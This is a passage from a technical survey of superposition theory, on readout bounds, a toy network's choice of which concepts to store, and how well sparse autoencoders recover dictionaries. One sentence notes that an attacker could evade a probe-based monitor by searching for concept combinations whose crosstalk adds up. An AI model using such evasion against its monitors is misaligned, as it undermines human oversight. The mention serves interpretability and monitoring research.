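The lower bound is harder to prove, because the direction that reads out a concept can differ from the direction that stores it. Garg and colleagues consider the m × m matrix of overlaps between readout and storage directions. Its rank is at most p, but its diagonal entries are close to 1, and such a matrix must have some large off-diagonal entries. The same argument applies to every large group of concepts, so each group contains an interfering pair. A theorem about graphs then implies that some readout interferes with at least 2k other concepts. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, and activating them together pushes the error above ε.

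The same paper constructs dictionaries where each concept's readout and storage directions are nearly orthogonal, even though the storage directions of different concepts are nearly parallel. This is possible because accurate readout requires only that each readout direction be nearly orthogonal to the *other* concepts' storage directions. This is another reason a good probe may be a poor steering vector. If all these vectors must have length close to 1, a concept's two directions have to agree.

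For a single set of active concepts, chosen before the directions are drawn, Vompa proves a much lower requirement. Without noise, every estimate is within ε with probability at least 1 − η if

$$p\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2m}{\eta}.$$

The difference comes from how the crosstalk terms add up. In a typical combination, k overlaps of size 1/√p have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a sum of about √k/√p. In the worst combination, they all have the same sign, and the sum is about k/√p. To keep the sum below a fixed ε, p must therefore grow like k in the typical case and like k² in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors.

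To put numbers on this, take a million concepts, 100 of them active, and ε = ½. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues does not apply here, because it would need more than 20 million concepts. However, a simpler result fills the gap. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, show that if bᵢ·wᵢ = 1 for every concept, the average squared overlap between readouts and other concepts is at least

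$$\frac{m-p}{p(m-1)},$$

which is about 1/p when m is much larger than p. At least one readout must have overlaps this large on average, and activating the 100 concepts that it responds to most strongly gives an error above ½ unless p is at least about 38,000.

| Decoder | Must work for | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 minimisation, random directions | One given code, at the 50% threshold | 1,311 |
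| Linear readout, random directions | One given code, 99% of the time | 12,600 by the Gaussian approximation, 15,300 by Vompa's guarantee |
| Linear readout, any directions | Every code | At least 38,000 |
| Linear readout, random directions | Every code | About 700,000 |

The last figure comes from adding the 100 largest of a million random overlaps, and it is close to one dimension per concept. Requiring success on every code increases the number of dimensions needed far less for ℓ1 minimisation. Garg and colleagues recount classical results showing that order k log(m/k) dimensions are still enough.

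Vompa checked a Gaussian approximation to the failure rate in simulations with up to 4,096 concepts, 512 dimensions and 24 active concepts, running 40,000 trials per setting. The approximation got closer to the measured failure rate as failures became rare, as they must be for a reliable readout.

The probability in Vompa's guarantee is partly over the random choice of directions, but a trained network has only one dictionary. If the average failure rate is 1%, at least 90% of random dictionaries fail on at most 10% of combinations, so the guarantee is weaker for any single dictionary. A theorem in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the case of a trained network because it fixes the dictionary and draws only the active concepts at random. For a single ReLU step and strengths of 0 or 1, it allows k up to order p/log m, provided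 no two directions overlap much and the directions cover the space evenly.

They also give an exact worst-case criterion that can be checked for any dictionary. For each concept, the criterion uses the sum of its k largest positive overlaps and the absolute values of its k − 1 most negative ones. Each concept has a bias that works for every set of up to k active concepts exactly when this sum is smaller than the squared length of the concept's direction. The bias must be low enough to silence the readout when the concept is absent and crosstalk is as positive as possible, but high enough to let the concept through when crosstalk is as negative as possible.

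One of the paper's examples has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with every overlap equal to +1/7 or −1/7. For k active concepts, the criterion is k/7 + (k − 1)/7 < 1, so the guarantee covers at most three. Yet the readout correctly recovers the paper's illustrative code, which has six active concepts.

If its assumptions hold, the typical-case result is the relevant one for estimating how well a readout works on ordinary text. The worst case matters for a monitor that someone may try to evade, because an attacker can search for combinations whose crosstalk adds up.

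### Which concepts a toy network stores

So far the dictionary was given. A network that has to read its own concepts can also choose the dictionary, and it may prefer to leave some concepts out. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, study this choice in a toy model that Anthropic introduced in 2022. The network compresses a sparse vector z to Wz and reconstructs it as

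$$\hat z=\operatorname{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wz+b).$$

Training adjusts W and the bias b to minimise the mean squared error. The main experiment has 10,000 equally important concepts, 50 of which are active on average, with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

When p is small, the trained network splits the concepts into two groups, even though they are statistically identical. The directions for one group have lengths of order 1, while those for the other have lengths near zero, so the network does not represent the second group. As p grows, the represented group expands until it includes every concept. Guo and colleagues call this a phase transition from partial to full representation. Superposition occurs on both sides of the transition, because the network always represents more than p concepts.

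Their theory assumes r represented concepts with equally long directions and treats the crosstalk on each as Gaussian noise. With k represented concepts active, its variance is

$$k\;\mathbb E[v^2]\;\frac{r-p}{p(r-1)},$$

where v is the strength of an active concept. The last factor is the smallest possible average squared overlap among r directions of equal length in p dimensions, the same floor as for linear readouts. The theory then picks the r that gives the lowest total error.

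The transition happens because leaving a concept out has a fixed cost, while the cost of representing it falls with p. An omitted concept adds an error of about (k/m)E[v²]. Representing all m concepts instead gives an error per concept of about

$$\frac{2\sigma_v^2k^2}{mp}\log\frac mk,$$

where σᵥ² is the variance of the strengths. The two costs are comparable when p is of order k log(m/k), which is the critical width. For these strengths, setting them exactly equal gives ½k log(m/k). The constant is only a rough guide, since the second formula is accurate only well above the transition.

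ℓ1 recovery has a threshold of the same order, but this does not mean that the toy network performs ℓ1 minimisation. The ℓ1 threshold is for exact recovery, whereas the toy network accepts errors on many concepts if this lowers the average.

In the trained networks with 10,000 concepts, the theory closely predicted the number of represented concepts and the loss at different widths. Rescaling the widths by the predicted formula also aligned the measured transitions for different k. None of these predictions were fitted to the trained networks' losses. The theory slightly overestimated the loss in the full-representation phase, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the model's finite size.

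It was less accurate when some concepts were more common than others. It captured the transition's shift to larger widths, but its asymptotic formula predicts no change in the loss, whereas the measured loss fell. The trained network gives common concepts a larger share of the dimensions, which reduces their crosstalk. A correction for this effect correctly predicts the direction of the change but is accurate only when the concepts' frequencies are nearly equal.

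Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove that overlapping directions help in a simplified version of the model only because the readout is nonlinear. This version replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as t³, drops the bias and makes each concept active with probability π. Compared with always outputting zero, a linear readout or a dictionary without overlaps reduces the squared error by at most order πp, while overlapping directions with a cubic readout can reduce it by order πp³. The upper and lower bounds match only if π is below about 1/p³, which is one in a thousand for p = 10 but about one in 70 billion for p = 4,096. The size of the benefit in this model is therefore still unknown for a layer as wide as a language model's when concepts are active at realistic frequencies.

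### Random directions, independent concepts and exact sparsity

Borobia and colleagues tested the assumption that directions are random on 40 released decoder matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from feed-forward layers. For each matrix, they computed the lowest average squared crosstalk that any linear readout could achieve and divided it by the theoretical floor. Random matrices of the same shapes had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005. All 40 released matrices had higher ratios, from 1.0055 to 1.2018.

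The excess seems to come from what the models learned, because autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised model had ratios of at most 1.0065. The random-direction formulas are therefore somewhat optimistic, but an average over all pairs can hide a few pairs with large overlaps. For the worst choice of strengths, a linear rule is certain to miss some concept once enough concepts are active, and each released matrix reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active concepts than a random matrix did. The directions in a learned dictionary may also differ from those the network uses.

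Correlated concepts are a larger concern if their directions are also similar. The ℓ1 threshold holds for any fixed code, so concepts can be correlated, but their directions must be independent of which concepts occur together. Vompa's example is that "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions. Suppose ten related concepts are active and each has an overlap of 0.2 with an absent eleventh. The crosstalk on the absent concept is 2, whereas ten random directions in 4,096 dimensions would typically produce about 0.05. When the eleventh concept is present, the same overlaps raise its score and make it easier to detect.

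Exact sparsity may be the least realistic assumption, since many concepts could be weakly active at once. If 100 of a million concepts have strength 1 and all the others have strength 0.01, the weak ones together contribute about as much squared length to the activation as the strong ones. For a decoder that recovers only the 100 strong concepts, this background is noise of length 10, the same length as the code itself.

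ℓ1 recovery tolerates noise if W does not shrink errors in the cone too much. *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* (2014) explains that the width of the cone controls the smallest shrinkage factor, which is about 1 − √(D/p) for directions of length 1. According to *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010), the error in the code is at most twice the length of the noise divided by this factor. With four times as many dimensions as the threshold requires, or about 5,200, the factor is ½ and the bound on the error is 40, which is useless for a code of length 10. If the background behaves like random noise and the decoder knows the sum of the strong concepts' strengths, the exact formula for constrained regression gives a much smaller error, at most about 5.8. Even then, a code that ℓ1 minimisation would recover perfectly without the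 background has an error more than half as long as the code itself.

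## Dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders

The ℓ1 threshold assumes a known dictionary, but nobody knows a language model's directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn them from activations, along with an encoder that computes the codes. No exact theory yet covers learning both together. The closest results concern idealised dictionary learning or much simpler autoencoders. In recent experiments on synthetic data, trained SAEs often missed directions that the data contained enough information to determine.

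### What changes when the dictionary is unknown

Let the columns of H be n activations of dimension p, and let the columns of Z be their codes. Classical dictionary learning minimises

$$\tfrac12\|H-DZ\|^2+\lambda\|Z\|_1$$

over both D and Z, where the m columns of D have length at most 1. With D fixed, this is the lasso. With Z fixed, it is a least-squares problem. Each half is convex, but the whole is not. Swapping two columns of D along with the matching rows of Z leaves the loss unchanged, while averaging the original and swapped solutions makes the two columns identical and usually raises the loss. A convex function is never higher at a midpoint than at both ends.

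The convex Gaussian min-max theorem therefore no longer applies directly. Its standard form also has a Gaussian matrix multiplying one unknown vector, whereas in dictionary learning two unknown matrices multiply each other.

Classical algorithms alternate between solving the lasso for every activation and updating the dictionary. An SAE replaces the lasso with a single layer, such as z = ReLU(Wh + b), and trains W, b and D together. This takes little enough compute to use on hundreds of millions of activations. But Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that learning a good map from activations to sparse codes is hard even when the dictionary is known, and that earlier work needed a specialised recurrent network to do it. They doubt that a nearly linear encoder is expressive enough.

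They also prove that learning the same dictionary every time does not guarantee the same codes. For example, suppose three columns of length 1 lie in one plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The columns at 0 and 120 degrees add up to the column at 60 degrees, so an SAE that allows two active units can reconstruct the 60-degree direction perfectly with either the middle column alone or the outer two.

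### How many activations determine a dictionary

A counting argument gives a rough lower limit on the data. The n activations provide np equations. The dictionary has pm unknown entries, and the codes have nk unknown strengths if k concepts are active per activation and we already know which ones. There are enough equations if

$$n\ge m\,\frac{p}{p-k}.$$

*Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2013) derives the same threshold with the replica method, assuming no noise and the best possible estimator, which knows the exact distributions that generated the dictionary and the codes. The threshold is far below an earlier guarantee, which required (k + 1) times the number of ways to choose k concepts out of m. For m = 256 and k = 8, that guarantee requires about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ activations, while the replica threshold at p = 64 is 293.

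The earlier *Statistical Mechanics of Dictionary Learning* (Sakata and Kabashima, 2012) analyzes a method that is given only the number of nonzero strengths and searches for the dictionary and codes with the smallest squared error. This method has a higher threshold. The table applies both formulas to three cases.

| Dimension p | Directions m | Active k | Best estimator | Least-squares search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
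| 47 | 100 | 10 | 127 | about 91,000 |
| 64 | 256 | 8 | 293 | about 23,000 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 100 | about 33,600 | about 136,000 |

By either formula, SAEs on language models are trained on enough activations. However, the formulas assume that all concepts are equally common. A concept present in only one activation per million would probably not occur at all among 136,000.

Even when the data contain enough information to determine the dictionary, an algorithm may fail to find it. With p/m = 0.5 and k/m = 0.2, the 2013 analysis puts the information threshold at 1.67 activations per direction, but up to 3.84 per direction, an algorithm can get trapped in a partly correct solution. Beyond that point only the correct solution remains, and Sakata and Kabashima suggest that a message-passing algorithm could then find it quickly. If more than about 32% of concepts are active at this p/m, the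 partly correct solution persists however much data one collects, though language-model concepts are presumably much sparser than that.

Neither analysis is a proof. The 2012 solution is unstable by the replica method's own criteria, and Sakata and Kabashima only conjecture that its threshold is an upper bound on the true one. Barbier and Macris (2021), in *Statistical limits of dictionary learning*, report that earlier replica studies of the best estimator relied on assumptions that give approximate formulas instead of exact ones. The problem is difficult because m grows along with n and p, so describing the solution requires a whole distribution of eigenvalues or singular values. A few overlaps are enough when the number of directions is fixed, as in the BBP transition.

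Barbier and Macris derive new formulas for the best reconstruction error on this basis. They believe the formulas are exact but do not prove it, and solving them for a general case was beyond the paper's scope. Even if solved, the formulas would give the error of a statistician who knows how the data were generated. They don't model an encoder or gradient descent, so they limit what an SAE could learn but don't predict the result of training one.

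### Autoencoders with an exact theory

*High-dimensional Asymptotics of Denoising Autoencoders* (Cui and Zdeborová, 2023) analyses a very small network trained to recover clean data points from noisy ones. The network's output is a multiple of the input plus the contribution of a few hidden units, and the encoder and decoder share weights. For data from a mixture of Gaussian clusters, the replica method gives fixed-point equations for the test error and for the overlap between the hidden units' weights and the cluster centres.

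With a single hidden unit and 700 dimensions, simulations closely matched both predictions, even though the theory describes the global minimum of a non-convex loss and ordinary gradient training is not guaranteed to find it. Cui and Zdeborová also tested the error formula on real images. They estimated the mean and covariance of handwritten 1s and 7s, and of two types of footwear, and used them to predict the test error of networks trained on 784 images. The predicted and measured errors agreed very well. They did not test the overlap prediction on images.

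When there is little noise, the output can be accurate even though the overlap is low, because copying the input is nearly enough and the hidden unit hardly learns the cluster centres. A low reconstruction error therefore does not imply that the learned directions are right, even in a network with one hidden unit. This theory does not cover SAEs, because they have more hidden units than input dimensions.

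The data in Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders*, are sparse, as in the superposition model. Each coordinate is zero with probability 1 − π and otherwise Gaussian, so the coordinates play the role of concepts. The encoder multiplies the data by a matrix and keeps only the signs, and the decoder is linear. If the code has r units per input coordinate, with r below 1, Kögler and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches an error of

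$$1-\frac{2}{\pi_0}\,r,\qquad \pi_0=3.14\ldots,$$

as a fraction of the data's variance. This is also the error for Gaussian data with no zeros at all. In high dimensions the weights follow the same path during training in both cases, so the network ignores the sparsity completely. Each code unit ends up mixing many concepts.

For other distributions, they observed that training ends either with every unit mixing all coordinates at random or with every unit representing a single coordinate. For coordinates with variance 1, the second state has the lower error if the average absolute value exceeds √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. If the nonzero values all have the same magnitude and random signs, this condition holds only when more than 64% of the coordinates are nonzero, so this autoencoder separates the concepts when they are dense and mixes them when they are sparse.

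The theorem proves that minimising reconstruction error can miss sparse structure entirely, but it does not apply to an SAE, whose code is wider than its input and whose training encourages sparsity. Kögler and colleagues also found that, in their model, applying a suitable nonlinear function to each output of the decoder lowers the error, and a decoder with several layers lowers it further.

### Recovery with the true dictionary and with a learned one

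In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on synthetic activations generated from a random dictionary. Each code had k active concepts with strengths between 0 and 1. They scored each method by matching each concept with one learned unit and averaging the correlations between true and estimated strengths. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to the order and scale of the units.

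They first gave an iterative lasso solver the true dictionary and varied p, with up to 200 concepts and 3 to 10 active. The score rose sharply to nearly 1 at around p = 2k log(m/k), and the rise was steeper for larger m. The SAEs' scores also rose with p but levelled off at 0.2 to 0.5, even where the lasso recovered the codes almost perfectly.

The lasso result confirms the shape of the predicted transition more than its position. For m = 100 and k = 10, 2k log(m/k) is 46, while the exact ℓ1 formula gives 33. Part of this gap is expected, because the formula gives the point at which half of the codes are recoverable, and the transition is wide at m = 100. Barin-Pacela and colleagues did not compare their measurements with the exact formula.

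To find out why SAEs fell short, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the lasso solver. Scores hardly improved, staying at about 0.15 to 0.4, while a classical alternating algorithm that learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95 when m was small. The SAEs' dictionary columns had the right lengths but the wrong directions, and correcting the lengths changed nothing. The researchers conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, although they blame the encoder in one appendix.

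The exception was the Top-K SAE, which keeps only the k largest activations instead of penalising their sum. With 100 concepts, its columns had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and it scored about 0.87 even on concept combinations absent from the training data.

The swap shows that a better encoder cannot fix a bad dictionary after training. The encoder used in training may still have caused the problem, because the dictionary adapts to the codes that encoder can produce. The alternating algorithm solves the lasso during training as well, which may be why it finds better directions.

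A weak sparsity penalty during training is another possible cause. The SAEs trained with a penalty of 0.0001, while the lasso solver used 0.1. With 100 concepts, the ReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their units. Barin-Pacela and colleagues still found a large gap when they varied the solver's penalty over three orders of magnitude, but this does not test whether a stronger penalty during SAE training would have produced a better dictionary. The success of Top-K fits this explanation because Top-K enforces sparsity directly.

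More data helped the alternating algorithm but not the SAEs. With m = 100, k = 10 and p = 47, the alternating algorithm's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples, just below the counting threshold of 127, to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and Top-K SAEs stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 with up to 100,000 examples, and a third type of SAE got worse.

With 5,000 or more concepts, the alternating algorithm failed too, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues call scalable dictionary learning the key open problem. But these runs used only 5,000 training examples. When there are no more examples than concepts (n ≤ m), a dictionary can contain every training example as a column and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active unit. No algorithm can then identify the true dictionary from sparsity and reconstruction alone. The counting argument predicts this failure, so it does not show that large dictionaries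 are hard to learn from enough data. In both experiments, the algorithm did well with about ten examples per concept.

### Two hundred fits without a recovery

Lack of data cannot explain the results in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026). The synthetic activations had 64 dimensions and 256 features. Each feature was active with probability 1/32, so about 8 were active at a time, with strengths between 1 and 2. The SAEs had the standard ReLU encoder and ℓ1 penalty, and trained on 262,144 examples, or 1,024 per feature. About 90 per feature would be enough according to the 2012 replica formula, although that formula assumes a different distribution of strengths.

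The experiment also varied *nesting*, in which one feature of a pair can be active only if the other is. For two nested features, the best dictionary under exact sparse coding provably merges them, using one column for the broader feature and one for the sum of both. To find where SAEs would start merging features instead of recovering them, Plascencia trained 20 SAEs from different starting points in each of ten settings of nesting, penalty and dictionary size. A run counted as recovery if each of the 256 features had its own column with a cosine of at least 0.95.

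None of the 200 SAEs recovered the dictionary, and none merged two features. In the best setting, an average of 3.6% of the features had a matching column. The median feature had a cosine of 0.47 to 0.73 with its closest column, depending on the setting. Random columns would give about 0.34 to 0.37, so training moved the columns towards the features but not close to matching them.

Reconstruction was nevertheless almost perfect, with an error of roughly 0.1% of the activations' squared length or less. An average of 75 to 123 units were active per example, counting even tiny activations, which is more than the 64 dimensions of the data. With that many columns in use, reconstruction can be accurate even if no column matches a feature.

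With the true dictionary, ℓ1 minimization could have recovered the codes, since its threshold for 8 active features out of 256 is only 37 dimensions. The number of active features varies between examples, but with 64 dimensions the threshold is about 17 active features, and only about 0.1% of examples have more.

A one-layer encoder would do much worse than ℓ1 minimisation here, even with the true directions. If each unit reads out its own feature's direction, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about 0.54. A threshold of 0.75 would switch on about 20 inactive features and miss about one of the 8 active ones. The true dictionary may therefore not minimise the SAE's loss. Plascencia lists the limited encoder as one possible cause, along with the number of features, the finite sample and the optimiser's path.

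Longer training did not change the outcome. In the setting with the best alignment among SAEs with 256 columns, doubling the number of updates raised the median cosine from 0.727 to 0.729. Switching from full-batch training to the usual small random batches gave 0.739 and was 64 times faster. Plascencia used this faster version for a companion grid of 3,300 SAEs across 165 settings. Again there were no recoveries and no merges, and the highest average share of matched features in any setting was 4.6%. A third of these SAEs had only 128 columns, so they could not have recovered all 256 features.

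Nesting made little difference, and recovery failed even without it. Its effect is hard to interpret because nested features are also 32 times rarer. Dictionary size mattered more. At one setting, increasing the dictionary from 256 to 512 columns raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%.

The recovery criterion is strict, since a single feature with a cosine of 0.94 would count as a failure, but the low median cosines show that the SAEs were not close to meeting it. A more important limitation is that every SAE had the same architecture and every dataset used the same random dictionary. The strongest penalty tested was 0.01, so the experiment does not cover penalties as strong as the lasso solver's 0.1.

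*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows that feature recovery can depend heavily on the SAE's architecture. The synthetic data had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, a Top-K SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other recent types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these was BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active units across a batch instead of the number in each example. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any column of the BatchTopK dictionary.

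The success of Top-K is surprising because this setting is below the ℓ1 threshold, which is about 117 dimensions for a typical nonnegative code even when the true dictionary is known. But a code has to be inferred from a single activation, whereas a dictionary column can be learned from every example in which its feature is active. An SAE could therefore learn the right directions and still assign wrong codes to many inputs.

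Top-K did less well when some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in language models. It recovered 43% of the features, compared with 7% to 9% for the other three types. All four recovered mainly the most common features. Each explained about 71% of the variance, so this measure could not be used to tell which type had recovered more features. Plascencia's negative result may therefore not extend to Top-K SAEs, but Top-K does not solve the problem for rare concepts.

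### Tests on language models

For a language model, nobody can compute the cosine with the true directions, so most evaluations measure how useful the codes are. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained probes on eight text classification datasets, using either the raw activations or the codes from a learned dictionary. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Input to the probe | Pythia-70M, 2,048 directions | Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 directions |
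|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Codes from the alternating algorithm | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The alternating algorithm beat the Top-K SAE on all eight datasets in Gemma-2-2B, by 1.2 points on average. Its lead over raw activations was only 0.17 points in both models, which in Pythia-70M is about the size of the variation between random seeds.

These results have little bearing on recovery, because a probe can succeed without the correct dictionary. A probe on raw activations can detect any concept that lies along a usable direction, and a probe on codes can combine several wrong columns to get the right answer. The synthetic experiments showed a clearer difference between the methods by testing them on new combinations of concepts. With 500 concepts, the alternating algorithm was 92% accurate on these and a linear probe was 83% accurate.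 Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE could score without learning much of a dictionary. One of their baselines freezes the dictionary at its random starting values, and another does the same to the encoder. A third lets the dictionary's columns change, but keeps each column's cosine similarity with its random starting value at 0.8 or above. They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

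| Measure | Baselines | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability, rated automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with individual units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures are not enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features. However, the constrained columns were only partly random. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the dictionary had 73,728 columns. For any direction, the closest random column typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Moving that column as far toward the direction as the constraint allows raises the cosine to about 0.67.

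An SAE under this constraint can learn much of a feature's direction, but it would almost never reach the 0.95 that Plascencia required. If it scores nearly as well as an ordinary SAE, these benchmarks do not depend on accurate directions. This is a problem for anyone who treats the scores as evidence of recovery, but it matters less to someone who only wants to edit a model and can measure the result directly.

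Reproducibility is more informative about recovery. If the data determine a single dictionary, two SAEs that both find it must have the same columns, though possibly in a different order. Nelson and colleagues note that training an SAE twice on the same data may produce different dictionaries, and that the codes can differ even when the dictionaries are similar. They modified the Top-K SAE to be more stable, and the new version also had lower reconstruction error.

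They also prove that agreement should be expected when reconstruction is accurate, the columns active in any two observed examples are close to orthogonal, and the combinations of active concepts are varied enough. Plascencia's nested features violate the last condition, because the dependent feature never appears without its partner. One can check the orthogonality condition on a trained SAE without knowing the true dictionary.

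If two runs learn different dictionaries, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement between runs rules out only random error, as in the split-half test for class means, because two SAEs with the same architecture can share a systematic error, such as merging the same nested features or omitting the same rare ones.
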